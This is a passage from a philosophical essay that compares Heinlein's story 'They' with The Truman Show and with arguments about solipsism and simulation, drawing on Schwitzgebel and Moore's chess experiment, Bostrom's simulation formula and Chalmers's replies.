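| Does he get out? | No; he faces new memories and another sequence | Yes; he remembers and leaves for the Moon | Yes; he sails to the edge of the set and walks out |

Gumm and Truman each produce something their captors need. If the deception stopped, missiles would reach their targets in Gumm's case, and a company would lose its most valuable programme in Truman's. Once either man knows his town is fake, he can find out what it is for. The patient's captors seem to want only to keep him from remembering, and Heinlein never says what would happen if he did.

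The two later victims can also leave the stage. Truman's boat runs into the painted sky, where he finds a door, and Gumm gets out of town and finds the real 1998. Both end up with proof that would convince a stranger. The patient might get out of the hospital and even out of New York, but as far as anyone can tell he would still be on the stage. He needs his memory, which the crew is about to tamper with.

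The stories also differ in how far the captors outrank the captive. Gumm has a rare gift and Truman is famous, but both are ordinary men in the hands of more powerful people. Heinlein made the imbalance much greater in "Goldfish Bowl" (1942), where unseen beings keep two men much as people keep fish, and the men can do nothing about it. The patient's captors seem less far above him than that, even though they can take down cities. They are bound by a Treaty, they expect him to escape within two days unless they act, and the Glaroon goes in person to play chess with him.

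None of this proves that he is the greater being, since a dangerous animal also needs careful keepers. The Glaroon's remark that they would be part of him if they understood his motives is better evidence, because a keeper does not expect to become part of an animal by understanding it.

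## Skepticism and the simulation argument

Philosophers seem to have made very little use of "They". Crooked Timber's discussion of solipsists mentions it, but only as a story that counts if one also allows stories with "fewer people than it looks." Delahoyde's comparison with Descartes appears in a teaching note on Heinlein. In *Philosophers' Science Fiction / Speculative Fiction Recommendations, Organized by Author / Director*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2016) collected ten recommendations each from 48 professional philosophers. Five chose something by Heinlein, including *Job* and "'All You Zombies—'", but nobody chose "They". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, also leaves it out of a list of fiction about simulations. The omission isn't surprising, since Bostrom says the list is incomplete and Heinlein's story has no computer in it.

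No well-known philosophical argument relies on the story, though somebody may have discussed it in a footnote or a seminar. The arguments about solipsism and simulation are still worth comparing with the story, but the philosophers did not make the comparison themselves.

### Losing at chess

In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015) test solipsism by experiment. Schwitzgebel, who narrates, considers a narrow form of it, in which his stream of conscious experience is all that exists, without even an unconscious mind behind it. He allows himself ordinary reasoning and his memories since the experiments began, but he doesn't assume that anything existed the day before. He then looks for signs of something that can do what his conscious mind cannot.

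He began with a spreadsheet that picked 20 four-digit numbers. He guessed which were prime, taking about two seconds over each, and then worked out the answers by hand. His guesses matched the hand calculations in 11 cases, and the spreadsheet's answers matched them in 19. The spreadsheet's one mismatch came from his own mistake in long division. If he had only dreamed up the spreadsheet, it is hard to see how it could have done so much better than he did.

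Next Schwitzgebel's graduate student, Alan Moore, read him a list of 20 three-digit numbers twice, and Schwitzgebel could recall only seven. Moore then showed him the full list and explained that it came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012. Schwitzgebel confirmed this. Since the seven numbers he remembered were on the list, something had apparently kept the other thirteen after he forgot them. A list of letters from a speech by Martin Luther King gave a similar result.

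Finally the two men played 20 games of speed chess, at about five seconds per move. If solipsism were true, nothing in the universe would play better chess than Schwitzgebel, so he should not have lost much more often than he won. Moore won 17 games, Schwitzgebel won two, and one was a stalemate. If each of the 19 decisive games had been a coin toss, Schwitzgebel would have lost 17 or more of them in about one of every 2,700 such matches.

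Schwitzgebel considers whether he might have dreamed his opponent. He replies that dreams of this kind are vague about the moves, whereas Moore's moves surprised him and he could see afterwards why they were good. If an unconscious part of his own mind chose them, something still exists besides his conscious experience, so the narrow form of solipsism is false. A determined solipsist could say that one experience simply follows another according to laws that happen to produce strong chess. Such laws are strained, as Schwitzgebel says, but he admits it is hard to know what laws to expect in a universe with only one mind.

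The patient's game with Hayward ended in stalemate, which gives him little evidence. If he had lost 17 games out of 20, he would have good evidence that Hayward has a mind, but not that Hayward is a doctor, because the Glaroon could presumably have beaten him just as easily. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept this limit, and say that their results are compatible with an evil demon. All three of their experiments test for something that can calculate, remember or plan better than one man's conscious mind, and whoever runs a staged world would need to do all of these things.

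The philosopher Jonathan Vogel has an argument that bears on deceivers. If a thing is round, that explains why it behaves as round things do, but if something that isn't round behaves the same way, the explanation has to be longer. Similarly, a single cloud explains why it is raining at both the front and the back of a house, while in a staged world somebody has to remember to arrange both. This is a reason to prefer the ordinary explanation as long as it works. The patient could answer that it seemed to fail on the day of the odd weather.

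### Bostrom's three alternatives

The simulation argument starts instead from the assumption that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, then asks what a "posthuman" civilization could do, meaning one that has most of the technology that physics allows. It could run an ancestor-simulation, which reproduces the mental lives of everyone in human history. To estimate the number of operations this would take, Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each and by the number of operations a brain performs in a year, and gets between 10³³ and 10³⁶. (His figures multiply out to about fifteen times that, which doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the simulation in a tiny fraction of a second.

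Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He gets there with a formula for the fraction of people who are simulated:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
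- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each interested civilization runs.

The 1 stands for a civilization's original history, which nobody simulated. Bostrom's first version of the formula also includes H, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. He assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as an original one, so H cancels out.

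To take some invented numbers, suppose that one civilization in 10 becomes posthuman, that one in 100 of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. Then f_P × f_I × N_I is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and:

f_sim = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999

About 999 people in every 1,000 would be simulated. If interested civilizations still ran the same average number of simulations (N_I), the fraction would fall to a half only if just one civilization in a million both survived and was interested in running them. Bostrom therefore thinks that if the third claim is false, one of the first two must be true.

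To get from the fraction to what a particular person should believe, he uses the example of a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. Likewise, if you knew that 99.9% of people with experiences like yours were simulated, and had no evidence about which group you were in, you should be 99.9% confident that you were simulated.

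Bostrom doesn't claim to know that we are in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three claims. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) still gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to specify a number.

### Starting from belief instead of doubt

Bostrom denies that his argument is a version of Descartes's demon. A skeptic imagines a deception and asks how we could rule it out, whereas Bostrom supposes that the world is much as we think it is and argues that what we know about computers should make us revise part of that view. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), who argues against taking the simulation possibility seriously, describes its appeal in the same way. He calls the scenarios "somewhat paranoid" but says their supporters ask us to take them seriously because our own picture of the world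 gives us reason to.

The patient has rejected that picture, so he couldn't use an argument that depends on physics and engineering, both of which he would have learned from books that the deceivers may have written.

Bostrom faces a similar problem, since people in a simulation would have learned their physics there. He considers both cases. If we are in a simulation, the third claim is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound, and the argument works as before. Either way, one of the three claims is true. The patient can't argue this way. If his world is staged, he is right, but if it isn't, his ordinary evidence is sound and gives him no reason to think that anyone stages worlds.

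The patient has no idea how common staged worlds are. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) shows how much this matters with an example about zoos. Suppose you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms. Then you should be 90% confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it is real. If the patient knew that nine out of ten wives were operatives, he would have an excellent reason to suspect Alice. Bostrom tries to supply such a figure for simulations, and so to justify the high starting odds that the patient assumes.

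The simulation argument gives much less support to the patient's other method, catching the deceivers in a mistake. Bostrom is "very skeptical" of people who report glitches. He thinks hallucination, bad memory and fraud are the most likely explanations even if we are simulated, since they would produce such reports in any world. Competent simulators would prevent the mistake or remove it from the witness's brain. In the 2003 paper he adds that they could go back a few seconds and run the scene again. The Glaroon's crew has roughly the same two remedies, new memories and a new sequence, but uses them years too late.

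### Careless versions, and some replies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to versions of the simulation argument that take the usual story about the world for granted, add a great many simulations to its future, and infer that we are probably in one of them. On the usual story, he points out, nobody in those simulations will see exactly what he sees, such as the particular set of books on his shelf, so he could rule out being simulated by looking at his bookcase. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning feels like cheating, and he thinks it fails against the best version of the argument.

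One reason is that a simulated man could be looking at the same books, and it wouldn't help him to start by assuming a story in which he doesn't exist. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers makes a related correction to the simulation argument. He bases it on what civilizations like ours do in general, because we may well know that we are not in the simulations our own descendants will create.

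Chalmers also thinks that Bostrom's list of alternatives is too short. Simulated people might be impossible, might need too much computing power, or might be outnumbered by the unsimulated humans and robots that posthuman civilizations create. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, raise a doubt of this kind. They argue that if panpsychism is true, roughly the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, we could perhaps live in a simulation only as brains in vats. This would rule out most of the people in Bostrom's argument, because they are simulated and have no brains outside the computer.

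In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that the energy required makes it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replied the same year that such objections assume a far more complete simulation than anyone needs. The simulators could leave out whatever is too small or too distant to notice and fill in details when somebody looks, as computer games do. This reply is a little hasty, because Vazza also calculated the energy needed for a coarse simulation of the Earth alone, though even that would include more than a world that exists only where people are looking.

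Bostrom's answer also brings the simulation closer to Heinlein's story. To make it cheap, he has turned it into a Potemkin village.

### A simulation of one mind

An anonymous correspondent thanked Bostrom for having "proved that my psychiatrist was wrong all along." Bostrom's website lists this as a misfiring compliment. The simulation argument applies equally to everyone, so it doesn't support one man's belief that he alone is the victim.

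Bostrom does consider something nearer to that belief, a me-simulation, in which the computer gives only one person a full mental life. It simulates everyone else, the shadow-people, just well enough to keep that person from noticing anything wrong. Bostrom isn't certain that anything could behave exactly like a person without having experiences.

Bostrom says that most simulated people would live in me-simulations, which each contain a single mind, only if there were about 100 billion times as many me-simulations as ancestor-simulations. The figure probably comes from his estimate of how many humans there have been. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion minds, so it takes 100 billion me-simulations to hold as many people as one ancestor-simulation. If there were only a billion me-simulations for each ancestor-simulation, just under 1% of simulated people (one billion out of 101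 billion) would live in me-simulations.

Me-simulations would also need much less computing power, which makes this ratio less hopeless than it sounds. If minds take up nearly all of the computation and shadow-people need none, the computing power for one ancestor-simulation could run 100 billion me-simulations, with the same total number of minds. In practice, a crowd that can fool someone for a lifetime would probably need some computing power, and the simulators would have to compute the scenery again each time. The philosopher Grace Helton suggests that they might choose such simulations anyway, because it could seem more ethical to create a world with fewer people who can suffer. Chalmers takes the possibility seriously but also points out that one simulation with a billion conscious people has a thousand times as many of them as a million simulations with one each.

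Bostrom allows in his 2025 FAQ that some people may have an extra reason for suspicion. Simulators might be especially interested in the famous and powerful, so a person in an astonishingly prominent position could reasonably wonder why he is there. Bostrom calls this reasoning "murky." It would not help Heinlein's patient much, because other people describe his life as ordinary. He has no acknowledged fame to point to, as a celebrity would, and infers his importance from the deception.

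The story also differs from a me-simulation in that the Glaroon, Alice and the rest of the crew around the victim have minds, though the blank-faced thousands may be something like shadow-people.

This matters if one tries to give the patient an argument like Bostrom's. Bostrom mentions in passing that somebody could construct a "Truman-Show-ification" argument, on which most people in our position would be living on a stage. But if each victim needs 1,000 deceivers with minds of their own, there can be as many victims as ordinary people only if there are also 1,000 deceivers for every ordinary person. Stagers could reduce that number by using mindless extras or sharing a crew among several victims, but a computer can copy a simulated world far more easily than the Glaroon can recruit another crew.

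### Would the patient's ordinary beliefs be true?

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that a person who had always lived in a simulation would be right about most things, although people usually assume such a person would be wrong about nearly everything. He breaks the hypothesis that we live in a simulation into three claims: physical processes consist of computations at a deeper level, beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and our minds are outside the physical world but interact with it. Many people already believe that a god made the world or that the mind is not physical, and they still believe that chairs exist. If all three claims were true, chairs would still exist, but their nature would be surprising.

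Chalmers now also puts this in terms of roles. A photon is whatever plays the photon's part in physics, so if something digital plays that part, it is a photon. The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat plainly has false beliefs about its surroundings. Chalmers concedes that the world would lack some of the qualities it seems to have, but says we already accept this about color. Apples are still red even though they don't have the simple, built-in redness they appear to have.

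The patient's chair and breakfast don't need this defence, since the crew seems to have supplied real ones. Philosophy Talk's *Is It Real or Is It Simulated?* distinguishes a computer-generated illusion from a world like Truman's, where the objects are real and the people are actors. In "They", the beliefs open to doubt are the ones everybody urges on the patient: that Alice is his wife, that Hayward is a doctor, and that New York is still there when he isn't.

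Chalmers's defence doesn't rescue these as well, even though Alice plays the role of a wife. Something that plays the role of a photon has to play it all the time, whereas Alice stops being a wife when she goes to report to the Glaroon. A complete simulation would also keep New York running whether or not the patient was there, but the crew has taken it down. The defence works for a complete world, but not for one in which the missing parts are exactly what the victim's beliefs are about.

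Bostrom's low-computation simulations are somewhere in between, and it is less clear what to say about them. In the appendices to *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines a bowl of ice melting over a day or so while nobody watches. The simulators could skip the melting and calculate only the water's final temperature. Anyone who came back and said the ice had melted slowly would then seem to be wrong, though the water would be as real as anything else in that world.

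Chalmers accepts that his reasoning doesn't guarantee that other people are conscious, since something might play a person's part in the world without feeling anything. Helton argues that life in a simulation with no other minds would be much worse for most of us, because knowing other people is so valuable. Chalmers agrees that it would be very bad, but he thinks it matters most that other people have minds, and less that we know they do.

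The patient has other minds around him, so in this respect he is better off than someone in a me-simulation. The creature that plays Alice may even feel some affection for him, since she asks the Glaroon to let him have the Taj Mahal. But she is also helping to keep him prisoner, and even if he correctly believed that she had a mind, he still wouldn't have the wife he thought he had.
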